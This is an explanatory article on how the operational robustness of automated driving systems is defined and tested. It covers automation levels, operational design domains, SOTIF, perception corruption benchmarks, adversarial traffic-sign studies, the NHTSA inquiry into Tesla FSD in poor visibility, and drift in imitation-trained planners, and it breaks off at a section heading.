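# Operational robustness of autonomous driving systems: how it is defined and tested

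## What an automated driving system does, and what "robust" can mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a vehicle in traffic in place of a person. Such systems run driverless taxis and shuttles, haul goods along fixed routes, and in some private cars take over from the driver in motorway queues. Operational robustness is the degree to which an ADS keeps driving acceptably, or stops safely, in the conditions it meets. Those conditions include heavy rain, failing sensors, erratic behaviour by other road users, and situations its developers did not anticipate. The people who build, test and license these systems agree that robustness matters but disagree about how to show it. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "robust" has at least three meanings and a system can be robust in one sense but not another.

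### The driving task and the levels of automation

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and recognising what is in them, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Choosing the destination and when to leave are not part of the task. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task for a sustained period. Automatic emergency braking is therefore not an ADS, because it acts only briefly, and a motorway assistant that steers and brakes is not one either, because a person still has to watch the road.

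J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over when the system cannot go on | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | A person | A person | A person | No system to restrict |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared by a person and the system | A person | A person | Restricted |
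| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system | A person | A person | Restricted |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The system | A person who stays ready for it | Restricted |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | The system | Restricted |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | The system | No restriction |

The term ADS applies to Levels 3 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level describes how the designers intended to divide driving between the human and the system, not how well the system drives, so a Level 4 shuttle can still drive poorly.

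The column on taking over matters most for robustness. When a component fails, or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, the user or the ADS has to perform what J3016 calls the fallback. At Level 3, the ADS alerts the user and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International does not prescribe how the vehicle stops, so it may halt in its current lane, move out of traffic, or return to its depot. These outcomes are very different on a fast road at night, so any credit a system gets for stopping has to depend on where it stopped.

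### From sensors to steering

Most designs divide the work into stages. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Perception software combines the readings, often with a detailed map, to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Prediction software estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner compares paths the vehicle could take and picks one that makes progress, obeys the rules and stays clear of where others may be. A controller turns the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

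Errors at one stage of this chain can affect the stages after it. If perception places a traffic cone half a metre too far to the left, the planner may correctly plan a path around the wrong spot. Later stages can also absorb errors. When the cameras lose the cone for a tenth of a second, tracking software carries its last position forward and the vehicle's behaviour does not change. A component's error rate therefore does not determine how the vehicle will behave.

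In the end-to-end variant, one neural network turns sensor readings into a path, or even directly into steering and pedal commands. Developers train such networks largely on recordings of human driving. Details that a modular system discards between stages, such as a hesitant pedestrian's posture, can still influence the network's decision. However, engineers have fewer intermediate results to test separately and more trouble tracing a failure to its cause. Many designs fall between modular and end-to-end and have the network output objects and lanes as well as the path.

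### Where the system should work, and where it finds itself

Every ADS below Level 5 has a limited operational design domain (ODD). SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One of its examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

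The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a scheme for describing an ODD. It has three branches: fixed scenery such as lanes, junctions and signs; environmental conditions such as rain, light and radio coverage; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. Developers set measurable limits on these attributes. For example, if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should limit rainfall to below 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on one another, such as a top speed of 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain. They can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. A developer who includes a broad attribute without qualification also includes everything that the scheme lists under it.

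The ODD is a specification, while the operational domain is the set of conditions that actually occur. ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development and testing, regards confusing the two as a typical misuse of the terms. ISO 34503 adds a target operational domain, the conditions in the place where an ADS will run, and a current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

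The relationship between these sets is not fully settled. ISO states in one paragraph that the target domain will often be a superset of the ODD, and in another that one can generally expect the ODD to be the superset. Both may be true from different standpoints. A city that orders driverless buses wants an ODD that covers everything in the city, but the company that runs them will then find things there that the specification left out. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticises J3016 for not relating the two at all and proposes a mathematical model. In this model, the operational domain has attributes, each with a value at every time and place, and the ODD is the subset of that domain in which a particular system can operate safely by design. Shakeri's example of an ODD consists of three statements: the road is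 a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Each is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD while all three are true.

The weakness of these three statements is what they omit, including rain, darkness and roadworks. ASAM accepts that no ODD can be absolutely complete, because nobody can list every aspect of an open world beforehand. An ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen list of attributes.

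The vehicle also has to notice when it is about to leave its ODD. Under ISO 34503, the ADS compares current conditions with the specification early enough to stop, hand over or continue in a reduced mode. *Operational Design Domain*, an explanation by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, states that the ADS can handle an exit safely if it detects the exit reliably. Detection largely depends on the vehicle's own sensors, which may already be impaired by the conditions causing the exit, such as rain. Not every lapse in conditions counts as an exit. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature uses its map and the car ahead to get through a short stretch of faded lines, and asks the user to take over only when a later stretch lasts longer.

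### Broken parts, and systems that work and are still inadequate

Some failures happen because part of the system malfunctions, as when a connector corrodes or a programming error crashes a process. The ISO 26262 series covers such faults in electrical and electronic systems. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and assumes the function would be safe if everything worked as intended.

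That assumption is doubtful for a machine that has to interpret its surroundings, so ISO (2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, to cover the gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequacies in a system that has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reduces the causes of these inadequacies to two, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. ISO's example of incomplete requirements is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in the specification. Its example of a technical limitation is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

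ISO 21448 also models how an insufficiency leads to harm. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. An activated insufficiency in a single component produces a wrong output. If nothing else in the system corrects it, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and harm follows when somebody is exposed to the hazard and nobody gains control in time. ISO 21448 lists lack of robustness among the causes of hazardous behaviour, specifically with respect to variations in sensor input, the rules of thumb that combine sensor data, and diverse environmental conditions. It adds that such causes matter especially where machine learning is involved.

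The standard sorts scenarios (stretches of traffic described over time) into four areas, according to whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) summarises the aim as minimising the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. When a test drive reveals a new problem, the scenario becomes known, and developers can then make it harmless by redesigning or restricting the function. They can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but they need a statistical argument that the remaining unknown hazardous ones are rare enough.

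In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note the standard's caveat that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand rare events may pose less risk than one situation that arises every wet evening. Risk depends on both severity and frequency, so developers need the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to estimate it from recordings by ordinary production cars, because they assume that isolated roadside observation cannot give a representative sample.

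They also take from ISO 21448 the requirement that a safety argument allow for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. The chance of meeting a triggering condition generally depends on the scenario. In an invented example, a car meets a lane closure once in 1,000 km, does a fifth of its driving at night, and drives in rain a tenth of the time. If these were independent, the car would meet two closures on rainy nights per 100,000 km. But if 80 per cent of the closures it meets are at night, because road crews avoid daytime traffic, it would meet eight.

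ISO 21448 provides a framework but leaves others to set the pass criteria. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, it does not supply quantities such as the number and probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", a phrase taken from ISO 26262 that describes something engineers can hardly measure. Both standards are under revision. Work on a new ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO's *Road vehicles* entry for the software part of ISO 26262 shows that a draft third edition is out for comment by ISO members.

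### Three meanings of "robust"

The definitions in J3016, ISO 34503 and ISO 21448 include neither "operational robustness" nor "robustness", and the longer phrase does not seem to have a standard definition elsewhere. The 1990 software glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' association, applies "robustness" to a system that "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", which suits a component that receives bad data. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary of artificial intelligence, defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". That is too strong for a road vehicle, which ought to slow down in fog and stop at a flood.

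Operational robustness here means the degree to which an ADS keeps driving acceptably, or stops safely, across the conditions it meets within its ODD and at the ODD's edges. The definition includes the edges because a developer could otherwise make a system appear more robust by excluding difficult conditions from the ODD, even if the vehicle still met them.

The definition covers three narrower ideas, which some notation helps distinguish. Let x be a kind of situation, f(x) the probability that the system fails in it, and p(x) the share of situations in actual use that are of that kind. The function p is the operational profile.

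- Tolerance of disturbed inputs means that f(x′) stays close to f(x) when x′ is the same situation with noise, dirt or rain in the sensor data. The comparison is between the system and itself, so a system that is equally bad in both has perfect tolerance.
- Adequate performance throughout the ODD means that f(x) stays below some limit for every x in the ODD, however rare.
- A low failure rate under the operational profile means that the sum of p(x)f(x) over all situations stays below some limit. Rare situations add little to the sum.

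In an invented example, a driverless car is travelling at night, in steady rain, on a road with two lanes in each direction. A crew has closed the right-hand lane with a slanting row of cones, and the closure is not on the car's map. The car's operational design domain includes darkness, rain of this intensity and roadworks.

Suppose first that the developers trained perception on thousands of dark, wet and noisy images, and that it detects the cones as early as it would on a dry afternoon. The planner, however, treats each cone as a separate obstacle, because nobody specified that a row of cones marks a boundary. It steers through a gap wide enough for the car and into the closed lane. The car tolerates disturbed inputs well but does not perform adequately throughout its ODD, and it would make the same mistake in sunshine. No component failed, so the case belongs under ISO 21448, and the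 scenario is unknown and hazardous until somebody discovers it.

A second car's camera system fails to pick out the cones among reflections on the wet road. The camera software also does badly when tested alone on disturbed images. But this car slows down in rain, its lidar detects the cones in time, and its planner merges left. The vehicle is therefore adequate even though its camera software lacks tolerance.

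The failure rate can differ from both. A third car might drive into the cones at every closure on a rainy night and make no other mistake. With the earlier figure of eight such closures per 100,000 km, it would fail once in 12,500 km. An operator whose limit is one failure in 10,000 km would accept it, even though it fails at every wet night-time closure. If the operator then moved the car to a city with twice as many roadworks, the rate would rise to one failure in 6,250 km and exceed the limit, although the software had not changed. A failure rate depends on both the system and its operational profile, so it does not automatically carry over to a new place.

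The car might also stop in the one open lane. J3016 allows that as a minimal risk condition, but the stopped car may still be a hazard to a driver approaching from behind in the rain. Or the car might request remote assistance. SAE International gives a very similar example, in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD, reports that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path from a person elsewhere. The ADS still does all the driving. Whether the outcome counts as robust depends on things that the automation level does not capture, such as where the car waits, for how long, and how many other cars need assistance at the same time.

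The evidence people accept depends on which of these meanings they have in mind, and five views are common. Machine learning researchers and component engineers tend to rely on tests of perception and planning. Statisticians and fleet operators look at road miles and the crashes that occur in them. Standards bodies and test organisations favour coverage of a defined set of scenarios, while simulation specialists often prefer to search directly for situations in which a system fails. Safety engineers want a safety case, a structured argument that draws on all of these, and regulators have been moving towards this approach too, most visibly in the UN regulation of 2026.

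## Perception: robustness to bad weather, failing sensors and altered scenes

The simplest reason to test perception on its own is that a planner cannot avoid a pedestrian who is missing from the data it receives. Crash records support this. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how a Tesla driver-assistance system performs in glare, dust and similar conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a group of crashes in which the system either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

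Testing perception separately also makes causes easier to establish. An engineer can take a recording of a street, add fog, run the software again and count the objects it no longer detects. Any difference is due to the fog, because nothing else has changed. On a real road, fog tends to come with wet tarmac, slower traffic and fewer pedestrians, and nobody can repeat the same scene without it. A recorded test also costs little, endangers nobody, and lets another laboratory try a different detector on identical scenes. It cannot show what the whole vehicle would have done, because the planner may compensate for a brief loss of detection or make its effects worse.

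### How cameras, lidar and radar degrade

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different ways because they measure different things. A camera needs an outside light source, while lidar emits its own light. Radar's waves are about four millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog scatters them very little.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Loses range and picks up false points from droplets | Loses little |
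| Rain and spray | Drops blur the image and wet roads reflect lights | Spray can look solid and wet tarmac returns few pulses | Loses some range in heavy rain |
| Low sun | Bright areas wash out | Stray light adds some noise | Unaffected |
| Darkness | More noise and motion blur | Largely unaffected | Unaffected |
| Dirt, ice or wet snow on the sensor | Hides the same part of every image | Blocks or weakens pulses | A thick wet layer weakens the signal |

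Fog weakens the signals that both cameras and lidar receive. In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β expresses the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If visibility is 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre, and a pedestrian 30 metres from a camera keeps about 17 per cent of their clear-air contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if β is the same at its wavelength, the returning pulse has about 3 per cent of its clear-air strength. A sensitive enough receiver can still detect the pedestrian, but it also picks up light reflected by droplets close to the car.

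Radar separates neighbouring objects poorly, and reflections from metal surfaces can make it detect objects that are not there. Many radar systems also discount reflections from stationary objects, because bridges and manhole covers produce so many of them, and this makes a stopped car harder to detect.

Clean sensors can also give conflicting readings. A camera that has rotated by one degree places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side. If a lidar frame arrives a tenth of a second late while the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, it misplaces stationary objects by three metres relative to the car. Lost frames have a similar effect because the software must estimate how the scene has changed since the last one.

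Some of these limits belong in the ODD. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright, oblique sunlight, and concludes that the ODD for such a car should describe lighting. The car must then be able to detect when glare has impaired its cameras.

### What sensor fusion can recover

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors. The software may detect objects with each sensor separately and then merge the detections, or a neural network may combine the measurements at an earlier stage. Fusion works best when one sensor can still measure what another cannot. At night, lidar still gives the position of an unlit pedestrian, and in fog, radar can still give the distance and speed of a car.

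A second sensor helps much less when the same condition impairs both. In an invented example, a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 30 per cent in fog, and one encounter in a hundred takes place in fog. Each sensor then misses about 0.4 per cent of pedestrians overall. In fog, both miss the same pedestrian 9 per cent of the time, even if their errors there are otherwise independent. That makes about 90 joint misses per 100,000 encounters overall, whereas multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates would predict only about 1.6.

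The example assumes that the software accepts an object if either sensor detects it. This rule also accepts both sensors' false alarms, so the car can brake unnecessarily for clouds of spray. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but loses much of the benefit of having two sensors in fog. A network that learns how much weight to give each sensor can do better than either fixed rule, provided its training included the conditions in which the weights should change.

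Results from real fog are encouraging. *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera that times its exposures to shut out light scattered by nearby droplets. The system weights each sensor according to distance and visibility. For distant pedestrians in difficult fog, its average precision was 17.2 points higher than that of the next best method. Many production cars lack two of these four types of sensor, so the gain reflects the hardware as well as the software.

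Fusion also makes perception depend on the calibration between sensors. If the camera has shifted, a network that looks up the image colour at each lidar point will match a pedestrian's points to the wall behind her. Both sensors still detect the pedestrian, and a detector using lidar alone would be unaffected.

### How a corruption benchmark works

The usual laboratory test is a corruption benchmark, which applies artificial disturbances to labelled recordings. An early example for driving is *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which adapted a method from image classification.

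The test begins with clean images in which people have marked the objects. One of the benchmark's three sources is the Cityscapes validation set, which contains 500 street images. Software then applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression), each at five severities. Every image therefore has 75 altered copies, and the labels stay valid because the objects have not moved. Developers must train without these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector works under disturbances it has not seen in training.

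Testers then score the detector on each set of copies. The detector reports each object with a confidence value. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for counting a report usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over the range of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over object classes.

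Let P(c,s) be the score under corruption c at severity s, and let P(clean) be the score on the original images. With C corruptions and S severities, the mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/(C × S)) × Σ P(c,s),

and the relative performance is

rPC = mPC / P(clean).

Suppose a detector scores 60 on clean images. Under fog of rising severity it scores 55, 48, 40, 32 and 25, and under noise 50, 45, 40, 30 and 15. The averages are 40 and 36, so its mean performance under corruption (mPC) is 38. Its relative performance under corruption (rPC), which is mPC divided by the clean score, is 63 per cent. A second detector scores 40 on clean images and 30 under corruption. Its rPC is higher, at 75 per cent, yet the first detector scores better both on clean images and under corruption. Relative performance measures only tolerance of disturbed inputs, the narrowest meaning of robustness, so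 a buyer would need the absolute scores too. The averages also hide the first detector's score of 15 under the heaviest noise, which may matter most.

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, standard detectors kept as little as 30 to 60 per cent of their clean performance. Later benchmarks extended the method to three-dimensional detection. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) applied it to lidar, because earlier corrupted datasets contained only isolated objects and a driving system has to find objects within a scene. Robo3D (2023) also tests lidar alone, while RoboBEV tests systems that combine several camera views into a map seen from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 33 models with RoboBEV in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2025) and found that those with better clean scores generally also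 did better under corruption. A model that scores better under corruption does not necessarily keep a larger share of its clean performance, as the invented pair of detectors shows.

The most widely used benchmarks for combined sensors are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which Dong, Kang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They defined 27 corruptions covering weather, sensor faults, motion, distorted objects and misalignment, and tested 24 detectors on them. Camera-only detectors were very vulnerable to image corruption, while detectors that fused lidar and cameras were more robust. Motion-related corruptions worsened every detector's performance. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), only the validation recordings are corrupted, not the training data. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies weather and other corruptions to the camera and lidar data of nuScenes together, at several severities.

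The 27 corruptions are still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares detectors on all of them and also tests different combinations of artificial pretraining noise and evaluation corruption. This matters because a network may learn to remove one kind of noise and gain nothing against another. The paper's KITTI-C scores are average precision for cars at moderate difficulty, so they don't measure performance on pedestrians or cyclists. The nuScenes-C scores cover ten object categories, as *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes.

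### Artificial fog and real fog

The main objection to these benchmarks is that image filters do not accurately reproduce weather. The 2019 benchmark, for example, simulates fog by adding random haze to the image without accounting for distance, so a pedestrian at five metres can be as hard to see as one at fifty. In real fog, the nearer pedestrian keeps far more contrast. A detector's drop in performance under this filter is a fair measure of its sensitivity to haze, but it does not show the distance at which the detector would miss a pedestrian in fog.

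An ODD limits rainfall in millimetres an hour, but a severity level such as "severity 3" doesn't correspond to a rainfall rate unless somebody has calibrated it. Without calibration, an engineer who knows the severity at which a detector's score drops sharply cannot use it to set a limit on where the vehicle may drive.

In research outside driving, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Robustness to artificial disturbances often carried over little or not at all to differences that arise naturally between datasets, which suggests caution in using artificial disturbances to test driving perception. Most of those natural differences did not involve weather, so the study does not establish whether the same is true of rain and fog.

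Simulations based more closely on physics do better. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) calculated how fog would weaken and scatter each lidar pulse. Detectors trained on the simulated fog performed better on recordings from real fog. This is good evidence that the simulation captures useful features of real fog, though predicting a detector's failure rate is harder than improving the detector.

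Real bad weather is hard to record in sufficient quantity and under controlled conditions. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe to collect bad-weather data for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), but still found extreme weather too rare to train on. They added recordings from a fog chamber, where fog density is controlled but the scene is simple. The Ithaca365 dataset contains repeated drives along the same roads in sun, rain and snow, which keeps the buildings constant but not the traffic. Simulated fog is therefore best for isolating a cause and comparing detectors, but real fog is needed to establish how much performance they will lose.

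Most benchmarks also apply one disturbance at a time, whereas conditions on the road combine. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Zhu (2025) distinguishes between whether an environmental factor is present, how it behaves, and how several factors interact. Wet tarmac, darkness and oncoming headlights may each be harmless alone but together hide a lane marking. Zhu looks for difficult conditions in workshops with experts and in records of Volkswagen test drives in which automated driving was disengaged. Those drives are hard to reconstruct because the only available description may be the car's own list of detected objects. Her program has to correct that list for objects the car missed and objects it detected that weren't there.

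### Altered signs and likely inputs

Besides bad weather, a detector may face deliberate deception. Researchers have shown that small changes to an object can make a neural network misread it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues filmed an altered stop sign from a moving car, and the classifier they had targeted misread it in 84.8 per cent of the frames. However, the classifier was a research network, and the researchers knew how it worked.

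Tests on commercial vehicles have given more mixed results. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that the camera system in older Teslas misread an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, which tested published attacks against the sign recognition in several commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of one car. Most attacks did not work on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had implied.

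The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems remember a sign they have recognised until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work in nearly every frame, because a single correct reading defeats it, while an attack that makes the system detect a false sign may need to work only briefly. The share of misread frames is thus a poor guide to how the vehicle behaves, and can overstate or understate an attack's effect.

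These attacks test worst-case robustness, that is, whether any input within a given distance of a correctly classified one produces an error. This is the right standard if an opponent can choose the input, but it can be misleading for ordinary driving, where the worst pattern of pixels may never occur. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connects robustness to ordinary use by weighting local robustness according to how often inputs occur.

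Their method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, each small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct label. For cell i, the tester estimates the probability q(i) that an input in actual use falls there and the share u(i) of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The probability of misclassification per input is then

pmi = Σ q(i) × u(i).

Suppose half of the inputs in one cell cause errors, but only one input in a million falls there. The cell adds 0.0000005 to the total error rate. Another cell has errors in only 1 per cent of its inputs but receives a tenth of all inputs, so it adds 0.001, which is 2,000 times as much. A worst-case search would probably report the first cell, but repairing the second would improve reliability far more. Zhao and colleagues use the term "operational adversarial examples" for errors on inputs that are likely to occur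 in use, and propose that testers look for these first.

The method is hard to scale because a camera image has millions of values, so nobody can list the cells, let alone label a sample from each. The 2021 paper demonstrates the method on simplified cases and lists labelled data and scalability as unsolved difficulties. Errors in q also carry over into the result, and q is least certain for rare conditions. The weighting doesn't cover sabotage either, because an attacker changes the profile on purpose. An operator needs both the weighted measure and the worst-case one, with the worst-case measure reserved for changes that somebody could plausibly make to a real street.

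### Which errors endanger somebody

Average precision is a flawed measure even when the weather in the test data is real, because it gives a pedestrian missed at 10 metres the same weight as one missed at 80. The nuScenes benchmark leaves out pedestrians more than 40 metres away but weights all those within that range equally. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming half a second's delay and firm braking, so it cannot stop for someone it first detects at 10 metres. If it misses someone at 80 metres, it still has several seconds to correct the error.

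Suppose two hypothetical detectors are each tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them nearby. Each detector misses 50, so both have a recall of 95 per cent, but the first misses only nearby pedestrians and the second only distant ones. If a nearby pedestrian counts ten times as much as a distant one, the first detector misses 26 per cent of the weighted total and the second 2.6 per cent. The second detector now ranks higher, but this ranking depends on a factor of ten that somebody had to choose.

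Distance is also only a rough guide to danger. For a car driving forwards to a junction, a pedestrian five metres behind it matters less than a cyclist approaching the same junction from 30 metres away. Philipp, Rehbein and colleagues including Zhu (2022) therefore define which areas and road users are relevant to a given manoeuvre and evaluate perception on those. Other metrics account for speed, direction and the likely severity of a collision.

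Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid choosing the weights by hand. They give a planner first the true objects and then the detected ones, and measure how much its predicted paths change. An error that leaves the paths unchanged barely affects the score. In scenes where this metric and the standard ones disagreed, human judges agreed with it 79 per cent of the time. However, the metric depends on the planner, so if the planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect one would look harmless.

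Standards are consistent with this view but do not prescribe a formula. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use machine learning. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for such a component from its role in the vehicle, manage training and test data accordingly, and build an argument that the component meets the requirements. A mAP figure alone is not enough for that argument, because the developer would still have to explain which objects the component missed.

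### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

The most detailed public case of degraded perception concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is not an automated driving system because a person has to watch the road and intervene. Tesla began to remove radar from the system's inputs in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Separate software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor, and NHTSA is investigating whether it does so and warns the driver in time.

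NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla had begun work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

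The engineering analysis that NHTSA (2026) opened concentrates on whether a driver has enough time to respond. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), some of which resemble a specification for the perception tests described above. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with physical measures of severity such as visibility range. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. Other requests concern an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

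In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for the counts of correct and incorrect detections, and for any loss of sensitivity that resulted from its efforts to reduce unnecessary braking. If visibility is seriously degraded in one minute out of 1,000, a detector that catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of good ones will give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones in 100,000 minutes. Drivers would soon stop paying attention to the warnings, so a developer is tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which causes it to miss more of the real cases.

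The nine crashes show that a system's ability to detect when its camera images are degraded needs testing as much as its ability to find objects. Corruption benchmarks that score only object detection don't test this. The crashes don't prove that cameras alone are inadequate, since better detection of degraded images or an earlier warning might have prevented some of them. Calculating a failure rate would also require the mileage driven in fog or glare, but NHTSA has asked for FSD's monthly mileage without asking for that figure.

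Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the radar document and the false alarms. The answers on detection distances and warning times were still due in August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way and covering 3,203,754 vehicles.

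## Planning: robustness to other drivers, perception errors and the planner's own mistakes

A vehicle with perfect perception can still crash if its planner responds badly to what it detects. Planning robustness consists of three abilities. The planner must respond acceptably when other road users behave unusually, for instance by walking along the lane or running a red light. It must tolerate perception that is wrong or late. It must also correct its own small errors, such as a drift of 20 centimetres towards the kerb, before they grow. A planner may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may brake well for a jaywalker but wander out of its lane on an empty road.

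### Why imitation leads to drift

Developers train many planners by imitation. A neural network learns from recorded situations to output the path that an expert took in each one. The expert is a human driver or, in simulation, a program with access to the exact position of everything in the scene. Experts rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back to it. When the trained planner makes a small error, the vehicle ends up in a position slightly different from those in the training data. The planner's next output is then less reliable, and the error tends to grow.

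Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the problem to the standard assumption in learning theory that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A planner violates this assumption because its own actions affect its later inputs.

A well-known bound shows how bad this can get. Suppose a planner makes T decisions on a trip and errs with probability ε at each one, as long as it is in states the expert would visit. Each decision that goes badly costs at most 1. The planner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

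T² × ε.

The square appears because the first error can occur at any of T steps and can make up to T decisions wrong. If errors did not affect later decisions, the excess would be at most T × ε.

For example, a planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in a ten-second drive. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and recovers from every error immediately, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.01. If it never recovers from its first error, so that every later decision is also bad, the expected number is about 0.5. Over 20 seconds, the figures are 0.02 and about 2, so doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number of bad decisions for the planner that recovers and roughly quadruples it for the one that doesn't.

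The bound is a worst case, and a planner that always recovers within a few decisions avoids the quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues proposed training planners to recover by letting them drive, recording what the expert would have done in the states they reached, and retraining on the enlarged data. Collecting such data on public roads would be dangerous, so developers use simulation or shift the vehicle's position in existing recordings. However, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that neither altered training data nor closed-loop training closed the gap.

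### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

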